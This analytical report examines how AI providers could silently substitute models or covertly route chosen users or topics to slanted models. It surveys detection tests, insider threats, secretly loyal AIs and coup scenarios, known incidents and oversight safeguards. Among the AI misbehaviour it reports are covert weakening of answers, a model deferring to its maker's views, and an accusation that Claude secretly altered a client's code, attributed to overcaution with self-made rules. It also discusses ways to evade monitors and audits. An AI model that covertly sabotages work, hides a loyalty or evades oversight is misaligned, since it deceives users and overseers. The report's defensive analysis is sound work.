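The reseller test worked because the official and the cheaper models differ in knowledge, whereas compressed copies of the same model barely do. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit versions on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B scored 62.8% and its compressed version 62.3%. On another benchmark, the compressed version of a larger Llama scored higher than the original. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also attribute a slightly low score to it.

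Cai and colleagues got much worse results from the MMD test than Gao and colleagues had. The test's power stayed below 20% against 8-bit versions of smaller models, even when the compressed model wrote every answer. The reason for the gap is unclear, since both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. The rank test's low scores on 8-bit weights make Cai and colleagues' result more believable, at least for small models.

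Checking for exact matches doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open-weight models, but the answers never fully matched those from the researchers' local copies, probably because of differences in chips and software.

A provider can also defeat any test it recognizes by using the advertised model for the test and a substitute for other requests. Published benchmarks are the most vulnerable because their questions are public. Ordinary-looking prompts are safer, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works. A passed audit is therefore good evidence that a provider is not substituting models, but weaker evidence if the provider is determined to hide it.

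Some APIs return *log-probabilities*, the scores the model gave its candidate tokens. They give much more information than the text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidates, while Anthropic did not return any. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and a provider can stop offering log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation more robust, though it also needs the provider's participation.

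### Closed models and chat apps

The rank test and API-TAIL require the named model's weights, so outsiders cannot run them on Claude or GPT-6. The MMD test needs only samples, but the reference samples must come from a trustworthy source. A tester can check a reseller against the official API, but can check the official API only against its own past answers and copies on partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. If Anthropic's API and Bedrock gave different answers, the tester would not know which was serving the named model.

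Official APIs also vary. Across the collections by Wu and colleagues, Astra's official score ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% on the same 25 questions. They did not separately compare the official API with itself, so it is unclear how often a reseller would gain or lose a flag without changing anything.

Border inputs can reveal changes in a closed model if the API lets the tester set the temperature and see the first token. Chauvin and colleagues found usable inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they surveyed. Two endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock could not be tested this way because Bedrock hid the models' reasoning, including the first token.

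Chat apps are even harder to test. Users usually can't set the temperature or control everything the app adds to a prompt, such as notes from earlier conversations or search results. The test itself can also trigger a model switch by reaching a usage limit. In June 2026, a Plus subscriber who sent ChatGPT 299 test messages in a row would have reached the limit partway through, and the test would have detected the resulting switch to a mini model.

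A product name may not define P₀. GPT-5 was the name of a routed system, so the "correct" distribution was a mixture, in proportions that OpenAI did not publish and could change. If the fast model's share of the answers rose from 70% to 90%, a good test for change might detect it, but no test could show that it violated OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI had never specified a share. A tester's results also come from the tester's own account and prompts, which the provider may handle differently from other people's.

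## Whether selective routing of chosen users or topics would be noticed

Someone with authority over a router could send certain users, or questions about certain topics, to a different model from the one everyone else gets. That model might write and reason just as well, and differ only in how it describes an election, a company or a war.

There is no publicly confirmed case of covert routing for a political or personal purpose. Researchers have raised the possibility because they worry that people inside the companies that build AI might misuse it.

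### Insiders and secretly loyal models

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, partly because leaders would need fewer people to cooperate. They named AI systems with hidden loyalties as one of the main risks.

Later work defines such loyalties more exactly. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, the *principal*, could be a state, a corporation or an executive at the AI company. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, includes loyalties unknown even to the developer.

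The nearest example in a deployed product is Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, its developer, called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty in the sense above, and it did not involve a second model. Rogue employees were partly responsible for the altered system prompts that Grok ran with in 2025. Those alterations are closer to the insider scenario, but they did not involve routing either.

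Most of this research is about training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say a company must also protect the systems that run a finished model from tampering, but they consider poisoned training data the main danger. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* deals with what happens after training. It starts from the hidden weakening of Claude Fable 5's answers about AI development. This weakening plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which Claude should be open about any way it is not fully helping.

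Forethought argues that a company could use similar methods to make an honest model less honest about a sensitive question, or to make an impartial one favour a particular government. The change could apply to a demographic group, a political party or one person, and the company could reverse it quickly. Governments might also press companies to make such changes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought presents this as technically possible and gives no example of it happening.

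Selective routing is hard to find through testing because testers may never reach the second model. But the rule that selects people is ordinary software or a setting, so an employee who opens it may be able to read whom it covers. With a loyalty trained into a model, testers can question the model as much as they like, but nobody can read the loyalty in its weights as they would read a document.

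Banerjee and Aarne regard systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That is reasonable if evaluators and the public get the same model, but a biased model that answers only a few hundred people might never be tested with those evaluations.

### What test accounts can reach

Cai and colleagues define an outside test by its prompts alone, but with selective routing the account matters as well. Let *x* be a prompt, *u* an account, and *S* the set of combinations that the rule selects. The answers then come from:

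- P₁, the substitute's distribution, if (*x*, *u*) is in *S*
- P₀, the named model's distribution, if it is not

If none of the tester's combinations is in *S*, every answer comes from the named model, so the test's power equals its false-alarm rate no matter how many queries the tester sends.

If the rule picks accounts at random, testers can improve their chances by using more accounts. With a share *p* of accounts selected and *m* test accounts:

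chance of including at least one selected account = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

| Accounts that the rule selects | Chance with 100 test accounts | Chance with 1,000 | Test accounts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, at random | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1%, at random | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01%, at random | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| A list of names with no tester on it | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

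Even if the sample includes a selected account, the tester still has to identify it. Suppose the rule selects 0.1% of accounts, and the tester checks 100 accounts using a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the sample contains 0.1 selected accounts, so the test produces 0.08 correct flags and about five false ones. Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. Testing the flagged accounts twice more, and keeping only those flagged each time, would raise this to about 80% if the errors are independent. Retesting would not change the 90.5% chance that the sample contained no selected accounts.

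Someone with a political or personal motive would be more likely to select people by name. A researcher could then detect the routing only by testing from the accounts of plausible targets, not from new accounts. Suppose a country has 1,000 political journalists and the routing rule covers 100 of them. If 50 journalists, chosen at random, let a researcher run tests from their accounts, the chance that the rule covers at least one of them is over 99%. However, the researcher has to guess the right group and persuade its members to help.

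Personal accounts are also harder to test than new ones, because a chat app adds different text to each user's prompt. Turning off memory and personal instructions removes some of these differences. The remaining differences could still cause a false alarm, and a journalist who already suspects the company may not question it.

### Topics and untouched answers

A rule that selects by topic applies to everyone who asks about that topic, so a tester can trigger it from any account, but only by asking about the right subject. If the rule covers one mayoral race, a test with 500 political questions will miss it unless one of them is about that race.

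The tester also needs an answer produced without the rule for comparison. It could be one saved before the rule began, if the named model hasn't changed since, or one from the same model on a partner's cloud platform, if the rule doesn't apply there. Without either, a tester can change one detail of the question and keep everything else the same. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends such matched comparisons for a list of likely principals, in situations where their interests are at stake.

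A tester could write 200 invented tax plans and ask the service to score each one twice, once as candidate A's plan and once as candidate B's. Suppose the service gives A's version the higher score in 120 cases and B's in 80. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

That would be good evidence of a slant but very weak evidence of routing, because the named model could have acquired the same slant from its training data. To show that a second model was responsible, the tester would need a log with a different model name, or would need to reach the named model another way and get even-handed marks. Matched questions can also miss a slant that exists. In the experiments the agenda describes, black-box audits could not tell models with narrow secret loyalties from ordinary ones.

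### The people affected

The selected people use the service far more than any tester does, so they might discover the rule themselves. Discovery is much more likely when the rule covers many people. If each person has a 1% chance of noticing something, checking it and making it public, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1% for a rule covering one person, 18% for 20 people and nearly 100% for 1,000.

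The 1% figure is invented and could be far too high. In the experiment with Civil War portraits, people did no better than chance at telling whether the model had changed, even though the two models differed a lot in quality. Someone who gets fluent, competent answers with a slight slant has less to notice and may never see anyone else's answer to the same question. But activists and investigative journalists are more suspicious than most users, and some have technical help.

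### How people discovered the known cases

The known cases of silent switching and hidden weakening give some idea of what exposes them. The delay in the table is the time between the start of the practice or fault and when outsiders knew about it.

| Case | Share affected | What gave it away | Delay | Was the provider trying to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's router fails on launch day | Not published | Poor answers, then OpenAI's admission | About a day | No; it was a fault |
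| Claude Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers | 0.8% of requests, rising to 16% | Complaints, then Anthropic's investigation | Five weeks to a public notice, six to an explanation | No; it was a fault |
| ChatGPT moves emotional messages to another model | Not published | A model name in data sent with the answers | Under four weeks | Partly: a blog post described routing for acute distress, but users got no notice |
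| GPT-5.2 answers for GPT-5.3-Codex | "A very small portion of traffic", by OpenAI's estimate | Slower answers, then a log | Hours, for one user | No, but most of the product didn't show it |
| Perplexity uses a fallback model | Not published | Worse answers, then the chief executive's explanation | Unknown | It showed the wrong label, by accident according to the company |
| Claude Fable 5 weakens answers about AI development | About 0.03% of traffic | A paragraph in the system card | Hours | It hid each weakened answer but published the policy |
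| Unofficial resellers supply cheap models as GPT-5 or other well-known ones | Unknown | Fingerprinting by researchers | Unknown | Apparently |

In four of the seven cases, worse or slower answers gave people a reason to investigate. Providers other than the resellers had usually disclosed something in advance or made a mistake they did not want to continue. The resellers apparently intended to deceive their customers, but they sold the wrong model to anyone who paid, so researchers could buy it too.

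The Fable 5 case comes closest to a company selecting a topic in its own interest. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that some customers and investors suspected Anthropic of keeping its best technology for its own competing products. Martin Casado, an investor in Cursor, an Anthropic customer and competitor, had predicted in April that only the makers of the most powerful models would eventually have access to them. The suspicion is understandable, but Anthropic published the policy, which counts against its being a covert commercial scheme.

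The critics were reacting to the paragraph in the system card, so the speed of that discovery is weak evidence of how quickly people would have found an unpublished policy. The people Goldman quotes on the model itself mostly talked about its strength. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, also thought the safeguards blocked too much, calling them "a little too trigger-happy".

Without the paragraph, a tester sending prompts typical of all traffic would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of getting even one answer weakened by the measure. AI researchers would have received weakened answers much more often, but they would probably have blamed the model's ability.

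### The cases that nobody has found

The cases in the table are a biased sample because it includes only those that someone discovered. Suppose there were 100 cases of silent switching, and half of them made the answers noticeably worse. If people discovered 60% of those and 4% of the rest, they would know of 30 cases with noticeably worse answers and two without. They might then conclude that silent switching nearly always lowers quality, even though it did so in only half the cases.

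The average delay among known cases will also be shorter than the average among all cases, because a case that began in 2025 and takes five years to discover can't be in the table yet.

The lack of confirmed political cases therefore has to be weighed against the chance of discovering one. If each case has a probability *d* of discovery by now, and there are *n* independent cases, then:

chance that all of them are still unknown = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

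If each case had a 60% chance of being found (*d* = 60%), there would be only a 6% chance that three cases had all stayed unknown, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that there are few or none. If *d* were 4%, there would be an even chance that 17 cases had all stayed unknown. The lack of known cases is therefore strong evidence against the kinds of selective routing that people would notice and weak evidence against other kinds, though this is no reason to think that undiscovered cases exist.

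A substitute of equal quality with a different slant would probably belong to the second group. Benchmarks would show no loss, programs would not break, and answers might arrive at the usual speed. The model's name could still appear in a log, as it did in ChatGPT and Codex, but users usually looked for it because something else had bothered them.

### Who inside the company would see traces

Employees can see much more than outsiders, although each group sees only part of the system.

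| Staff | What they could see | Why it might look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment engineers | The rule, who added it and when | Routers already contain rules for topics, accounts and subscriptions |
| Billing staff | Requests sold as one model but run at another's cost | Fallbacks and usage limits cause the same mismatch |
| Capacity planners | Chips in use for a model with very little traffic | Trial versions also get little traffic |
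| Evaluation staff | A model in service without any test results | They may work from a list of models that doesn't include it |

Rules that single out accounts are already routine. OpenAI restricts flagged Codex accounts, and according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a personal blog, these restrictions could expire without any action by the user. It also takes action against an organization on its API when suspicious cybersecurity activity in the organization's traffic passes a set threshold. Customers have to set up a project and a list of approved network addresses before sending requests to GPT-6 Cyber.

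These measures all have a plausible safety purpose, and OpenAI has described them publicly. But an engineer who works with such rules every day has little reason to be surprised by another one. If a rule sent 40 accounts to a different model, the engineer might assume that the safety team had flagged those accounts, and might think it improper to ask why. Privacy limits could also stop the engineer from reading the conversations to check.

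Selective routing might affect too little traffic to attract attention, though still enough to measure. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and 100 selected people send 20 each, they account for 2,000 requests, or 20 in a million. Records can be detailed enough to show a share this small, as Anthropic's were for misrouting on Google's platform, but Anthropic knew which records to examine because it had already found the fault.

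### Fewer people in the process

AI systems now do much of the work through which employees would once have come across a new routing rule. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two records per thousand, the paper estimates that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity, or less.

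These figures do not show how anyone reviews changes to a router. A company can require human approval for routing rules even if AI writes nearly all its code, and people at the leading companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. The automated monitors also check far more than employees could. What a monitor is designed to detect determines whether it would flag a rule that a senior manager had requested. The monitors that Pistillo and colleagues describe look for harmful or unwanted behaviour by the agents themselves.

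A rule is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance of a leak is 18% in the first year and 64% over five years. If three people know, the chances are 6% and 26%. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns, in part, that when leaders can give work to AI systems instead of employees, fewer people can object or talk.

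An employee who found such a rule would also have to recognize it as wrong. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed measures that change answers for some users or topics. Staff could cite the pledge when reporting a violation, whereas without one they may be able to say only that a rule looked odd.

### The case for discovery

The strongest reason to expect discovery is that whoever runs a covert routing rule has to keep it secret from everyone for as long as it lasts, and a single saved log, old copy of the settings or former employee could reveal it. The records may also outlast the rule, so switching it off might not protect the person who ordered it.

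A routing rule with a political or personal purpose also has to benefit somebody. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a starting point they lack when a model's bad behaviour emerged by accident. Few people and organizations have both a strong interest in slanting a popular chatbot and the power to do it, so testers can begin with them and ask the chatbot about each one's rivals, scandals and elections.

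A selective routing rule is also easier to find when it is used for something important. Changing an election would usually mean reaching many thousands of voters, some of whom would compare answers or share screenshots. Someone would probably discover the rule within months, at least if it slanted answers enough to affect votes.

Employees at these companies may also be harder to keep quiet than the calculation above suggests. They saw how strongly people reacted to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. Many would probably consider a covert political rule much worse, and some would risk their jobs to stop it.

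### The case against discovery

These arguments are much weaker for a routing rule that covers only a few people. One judge, regulator or journalist might be worth influencing, and a rule for one account would affect almost no traffic and give nobody a reason to compare answers. Outside testers would not reach the substitute model unless that person asked them for help. If the substitute were as capable as the named model, discovery would depend almost entirely on the company's internal records and employees.

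The person responsible might also be senior enough to decide who sees those records. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that companies trust nobody automatically with access to the systems that train models, not even executives. The same reasoning applies to routers. Banerjee and Aarne call for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, strict access controls and programmes for detecting insider threats, but they consider the whole area seriously underdeveloped.

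Even if someone discovered a difference, they might not be able to prove what it meant. In autumn 2026, Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating service Keeper, accused Claude of secretly rewriting some of the company's code so that its matching system ignored members' stated preferences about skin tone. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that an audit with a Google model found the change. Kozloski published a code change that listed Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, and he said about 6.5% of members were affected.

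Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has set for itself during a long task. He denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus's explanation is plausible, and nothing in the dispute points to routing or a second model. Even though Kozloski had the altered code and Keeper had logs of the sessions in which Claude wrote it, people outside the two companies could not establish whether Claude had made a mistake or acted on purpose. A journalist who suspected a slant in a chatbot's answers would usually have only those answers as evidence.

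## Disclosure, records and proof of the model served

Someone who has only a chatbot's answers can rarely prove which model wrote them, so better evidence has to come from the provider. The provider can easily supply notices and model names, but customers have to trust it to report them correctly. More demanding methods replace some of that trust with trust in an auditor, a chip manufacturer or mathematics.

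### Model names in notices and responses

A provider can show a model name on the screen or in an API response with almost no effort. The name is usually enough to identify the model served if the provider is honest and its software works. But a dishonest provider can show any name, and a bug can show the wrong one, as apparently happened at Perplexity.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each API response names the model that produced it. If a classifier stopped the first model and a second model took over, a separate block names both models and the reason, such as "cyber" or "bio". The response also lists every attempt, with the tokens each model used.

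Developers can still misread these records. When an answer is streamed, the first data sent include the name of the model that started it. If a classifier stops that model partway, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. A program that saved only the first name would then credit Fable 5 with an answer that Opus 4.8 completed. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model. Those responses contain no handoff block, because no model declined. A program that counts handoff blocks would therefore record one fallback even if Opus had answered ten messages in a row.

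Anthropic recommends fallbacks for some categories of refusal but does not publish its choices for each model. In categories without a recommended fallback, the refusal stands. Developers who want to know in advance which models might answer can name up to three permitted fallbacks. Only a classifier triggers a fallback, so if the requested model is overloaded, the developer gets an error rather than an answer from another model.

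Testers also need a record of which model served each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents how Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, records this for Claude models. Inspect can use Anthropic's automatic fallback to another model only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, it ignores the fallback setting and displays a warning. The same test of "Fable 5" could therefore include answers from Opus on Anthropic's API and refusals on the other platforms.

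Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists a field for the model version that generated each response. OpenAI told Codex users in early 2026 that API request logs would name the responding model. Its API now returns an error when its cybersecurity checks block a request to GPT-5.6 Cyber or GPT-6 Cyber, so customers can't mistake the block for an answer. But OpenAI also warns approved security customers in *Cybersecurity checks* that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their access. Two organizations that use the same alias may therefore reach different models.

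Labels in chat apps are harder to check. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user claimed that ChatGPT displayed "5.6 Sol used" on messages that a mini model had written. Another user mentioned a data field that named gpt-5.5-mini, while a third denied that OpenAI sends such information to users. These claims are unconfirmed. If the field and the label did disagree, users would need OpenAI's records to tell which, if either, was right.

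### Fixed names, moving names and release notes

The usefulness of a model name in a log depends on what the provider promises the name refers to. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 refers permanently to one snapshot even though it contains no date, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The rule changed with the 4.6 generation, so developers can't tell from the form of an undated name whether it is permanently tied to one snapshot or is an alias.

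Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's permanent name. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic that chooses each word from the model's scores. Anthropic tells developers that an update to these surrounding systems is the most likely cause of an unexpected difference in behavior. The 2025 misrouting would not have broken a promise about weights, because both groups of servers apparently ran Sonnet 4.

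Google can serve a different model even when a developer requests a specific version. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash for general use. On 18 September, it told developers that the older Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to 3.8 Flash from 1 December, at Flash's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

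Redirecting requests to another model keeps old programs working, which many customers presumably want. But a developer who misses the announcement may not learn that the model has changed. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June instead of redirecting its requests. A shutdown is more disruptive because programs stop working, but their owners will eventually notice.

A customer may first notice that an alias has moved to a different model when the bill changes. In *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, a user of Google's API complained that gemini-flash-latest had moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash around 21 July. The user had made about 47,800 short requests and blamed the faster depletion on higher prices and hidden reasoning, which Google charges for as output. Google did release 3.6 Flash on 21 July, but its changelog entry doesn't mention the alias. The complaint about prices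 fits the changelog less well, because Google had moved the alias to 3.5 Flash in May and priced 3.6 Flash lower than 3.5 Flash.

OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model currently in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it in June, August, October and November 2026, and recommends using other model names in commercial products. Behaviour can also change under a more specific name. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt that gives GPT-5.2 Instant its default personality in ChatGPT. In February, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

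A model name can also stay the same while a fault affects the model's results. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed an error in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. It advised developers who used images to repeat their evaluations. Someone who had tested GPT-6 Sol with images on 23 September would have recorded the correct model name, but their results would have been out of date after the fix.

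| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that can lead to another model | Aliases such as chat-latest | Short names of some models before the 4.6 generation | "Latest" aliases and some deprecated version names |
| Where developers can see which model answered | API request logs | Model field, handoff block and list of attempts | Model version field on Google Cloud |
| What a request blocked by a safety check returns | An error, for the cyber models | A refusal, or a fallback answer if the developer has set one up | Filter results in a separate field on Google Cloud |

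Outsiders have also lost some of the data they could use to check these names. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not. Astra also doesn't let developers set the temperature, and Google deprecated its own temperature setting in July. These changes make the companies' statements harder to verify, though the companies may have had good technical reasons for them.

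### A model's answer about its own identity

Turley suggested asking ChatGPT directly to learn which model was active. A language model cannot inspect its own weights to find out, so the name it gives comes from its training or from the provider's system prompt.

Cai and colleagues changed models' answers by telling Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Qwen2, in a hidden instruction, that they were Llama, made by Meta. This didn't always work, and one reply named Mistral AI, not Meta, as the company that had trained the model.

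If a provider puts the same name in both models' system prompts, and each model gives that name 98% of the time when asked, then *L* for that answer in the odds rule used for complaints is 0.98/0.98 = 1, so the answer is no evidence of which model is running. An unexpected name is a better reason to investigate, but it can also come from training data that contained another chatbot's answers.

ChatGPT could make its answer about which model is running more reliable by looking up the active model and adding the name to the prompt. The answer would then repeat the provider's own label, and the user would have to trust it as much as a label on the screen.

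### Approval, logs and outside auditors

Better internal records can catch an employee who changes a router without permission, which a label on an answer cannot do. A company can require a second person to approve every routing change. This costs little, but it delays urgent repairs unless the company allows emergency changes to be approved afterwards. It also fails if the approver works for the person making the change and feels unable to refuse, or approves dozens of changes a day without reading them.

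Routing rules that target named accounts need more scrutiny than changes to a difficulty threshold. A request to reroute 40 accounts could include the reason, the supporting evidence and an end date, which would give the approver something specific to check. Providing these details would take an honest safety team only a few minutes.

The company also needs a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It can build one with *hashes*, short codes that change completely if anything in the underlying data changes. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*-th log entry and *H* the function that computes the hash. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

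*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Suppose entry 500 records a routing rule for 40 accounts, and someone deletes it when the log has reached entry 900. Every hash from 500 onwards changes. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside auditor each day, the auditor will see that the altered log no longer matches the hashes already received. But this protects only changes that someone logged, so the servers also have to reject any routing rule that isn't in the log.

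An auditor with access to the rules can replay a routing decision by feeding the request's recorded inputs into the router version active at the time and checking whether it selects the same model. If an employee bypassed the router, the recorded and replayed choices will differ.

In the earlier example of selective routing, 20 requests in a million went to a different model. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have only an 18% chance of including one of them. The auditor could instead replay every request through the router, which may be practical because many routers are far smaller than the models they choose between. A program can make the comparison inside the company's systems, so nobody has to read the conversations.

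If someone put the improper rule into the official router, every replay will match. The auditor then has to read the rule and ask why it exists. That is easy with a list of accounts but much harder with a router that learned from data, as GPT-5's did, because its weights don't contain a readable rule. The auditor can still check what information the router receives. A router that never receives the user's name or account number can't look them up, although the text of a request may still reveal who wrote it.

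Auditors reduce how much customers have to trust the provider, but they depend on the provider for access. The provider could show them an accurate router and log for one part of the service and leave out another part. Auditors also need enough independence to publish bad results about the provider, which probably pays them.

### One attested request

Attestation reduces this dependence on the provider, because the chip signs the record instead. The chip runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. Nvidia builds this feature into recent AI chips.

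An attested request could work like this:

1. The provider loads the inference software and the model's weights into the protected area, which computes a hash of each.
2. The provider publishes the expected hashes and the source code of the software, so that outsiders can check what the software does.
3. The customer's program sends the server a new random number.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and an encryption key that belongs to the protected area. It signs with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
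5. The customer's program checks the signature and the random number, and looks for the hashes on the published list. If a check fails, it sends nothing.
6. It encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can read it. The answer comes back through the same encrypted connection.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report, and the encryption key prevents it from showing a genuine report from one machine while answering from another. The hash of the weights is essential because the same inference software can run many different models.

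A company can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing its weights. A customer can't tell from the hash alone whether the model is good, unbiased or even the one advertised. But an auditor could test the model with that hash, and customers could then check whether the same model answered them. This would help with selective routing, where testers may never reach the model that a targeted person gets.

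Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protected environment.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Time to the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
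| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which would need about 3% more chips to produce the same amount of text. Users would not notice the extra 11 milliseconds before the first token. But the test used a small model that fits on one chip. The largest models run across many chips that constantly exchange data, and protecting those connections could add more overhead.

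Attestation makes customers depend on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty. Anyone who extracts a signing key can produce convincing false reports. The provider also has physical control of the machines, which gives it better opportunities for an attack than a remote hacker has. Both the provider and its customers have to do extra work, since a report only protects customers whose programs check it.

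Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of the AI features on Apple devices, makes these checks routine. Apple publishes its server software in a public log that it can add to but not quietly rewrite. A device sends its request only to servers that prove they are running software from that log. Because everyone can see the same log, Apple cannot easily approve special software for one person without leaving a public trace.

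Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect privacy rather than to prove which model answered, but one of its measures also makes selective routing harder. Apple removes identifying information from requests and sends them through a relay run by another company. The part of the system that assigns requests to servers doesn't receive the sender's identity, so it has no direct way to choose a special server for a particular journalist. This would be harder to do in a service like ChatGPT, which uses accounts to apply subscriptions, memories and safety restrictions.

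### Recomputed samples and cryptographic proofs

A provider can also let an auditor recompute some of its answers. The auditor needs the prompt, the settings, the seed and a trusted copy of the model. Chips round numbers differently, so the check has to allow small differences.

The provider has to commit to its records, for example by publishing a hash of each day's answers, before the auditor chooses which answers to recompute. Otherwise the provider could wait for the selection and rerun those requests on the model it claims to serve.

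Let *s* be the share of answers that the auditor recomputes and *k* the number of substituted answers. If the auditor recognizes every substitute, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

| Substituted answers, if the auditor checks 1 in 1,000 | Number | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One person's 20 requests in a day | 20 | 2% |
| The same person's requests over 30 days | 600 | 45% |
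| 100 people's requests in a day | 2,000 | 86% |

Having the auditor sample real traffic is much better than testing from outside, because real traffic includes the selected people's requests. It adds only about 0.1% more computation. The main drawback is privacy, because the auditor's system has to process real conversations. Closed providers would also have to give that system access to their weights.

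A dishonest provider could leave the substituted answers out of its records. To prevent this, the service could give each user a signed receipt containing the hash of the answer. Users could then check that the hash appears in that day's records, though few would unless their app did it automatically.

Cryptographic proofs of inference work without a trusted chip or an auditor. The provider commits to a set of weights and computes a proof that an answer follows from those weights and the customer's prompt. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the customer can verify this without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues point out that the extra computation is still substantial for large language models. A provider might be able to produce a proof for an occasional disputed answer long before it could produce one for every message.

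### Proving the routing decision

All these methods can prove which model answered, but not that the provider followed its published routing rule. Suppose the rule assigns hard questions to model A and easy ones to model B, but the provider sends a hard question to B to save money. The provider has broken its rule, but the chip's attestation correctly shows that B ran, recomputing the answer with B gives the same text, and a cryptographic proof for B is valid.

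The same problem arises if both models are official parts of the product and an employee sends a chosen group of users to the one with the preferred slant. A signed report for each answer would look ordinary. To detect the problem, the users would need to know which model the routing rule should have selected for them.

To prove the choice as well, the provider has to attest the router. A receipt for the request would then need to link these items:

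- the hash of the router's software and, if it is a trained model, its weights
- the threshold and other settings in force at the time
- the inputs that the router received
- the model it chose
- the attestation report from the server that answered

A provider may not want to publish its threshold, because attackers could use it to avoid a safety classifier and competitors could learn about its costs. It could instead publish only a hash of its settings and let an auditor read the settings themselves. Customers would then know that the same settings applied to everyone, but would rely on the auditor to judge whether those settings were acceptable.

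An attested router can still make the wrong choice if someone gives it false information. Suppose the published rule sends accounts with a risk score above 0.9 to a weaker model. An employee could reroute 40 people by setting their scores to 0.95, without touching the router. The router would apply the rule correctly, and the receipt would prove it. The provider therefore has to protect the account database and the classifiers too, or at least record who changed each score and why.

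Cryptographic proofs may become practical first for routing decisions. A router can be tiny compared with the model that writes the answer, so proving its decision should require much less computation. The proof would not show whether the risk score was produced honestly.

An app can also bypass the system by accepting an answer without a valid receipt. Attestation is much more useful if the app rejects such answers, as Apple's devices reject unverified servers. If the provider also makes the app, outsiders have to be able to inspect the app too.

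### Legal duties

Several laws bear on silent substitution, though they mainly address other problems. The EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A provider can meet that duty without naming the model. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them, but this documentation doesn't record which model answered a request.

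California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model's capabilities and risks when they release it. Like the EU's duty to document models, this requirement applies to each release rather than to each answer.

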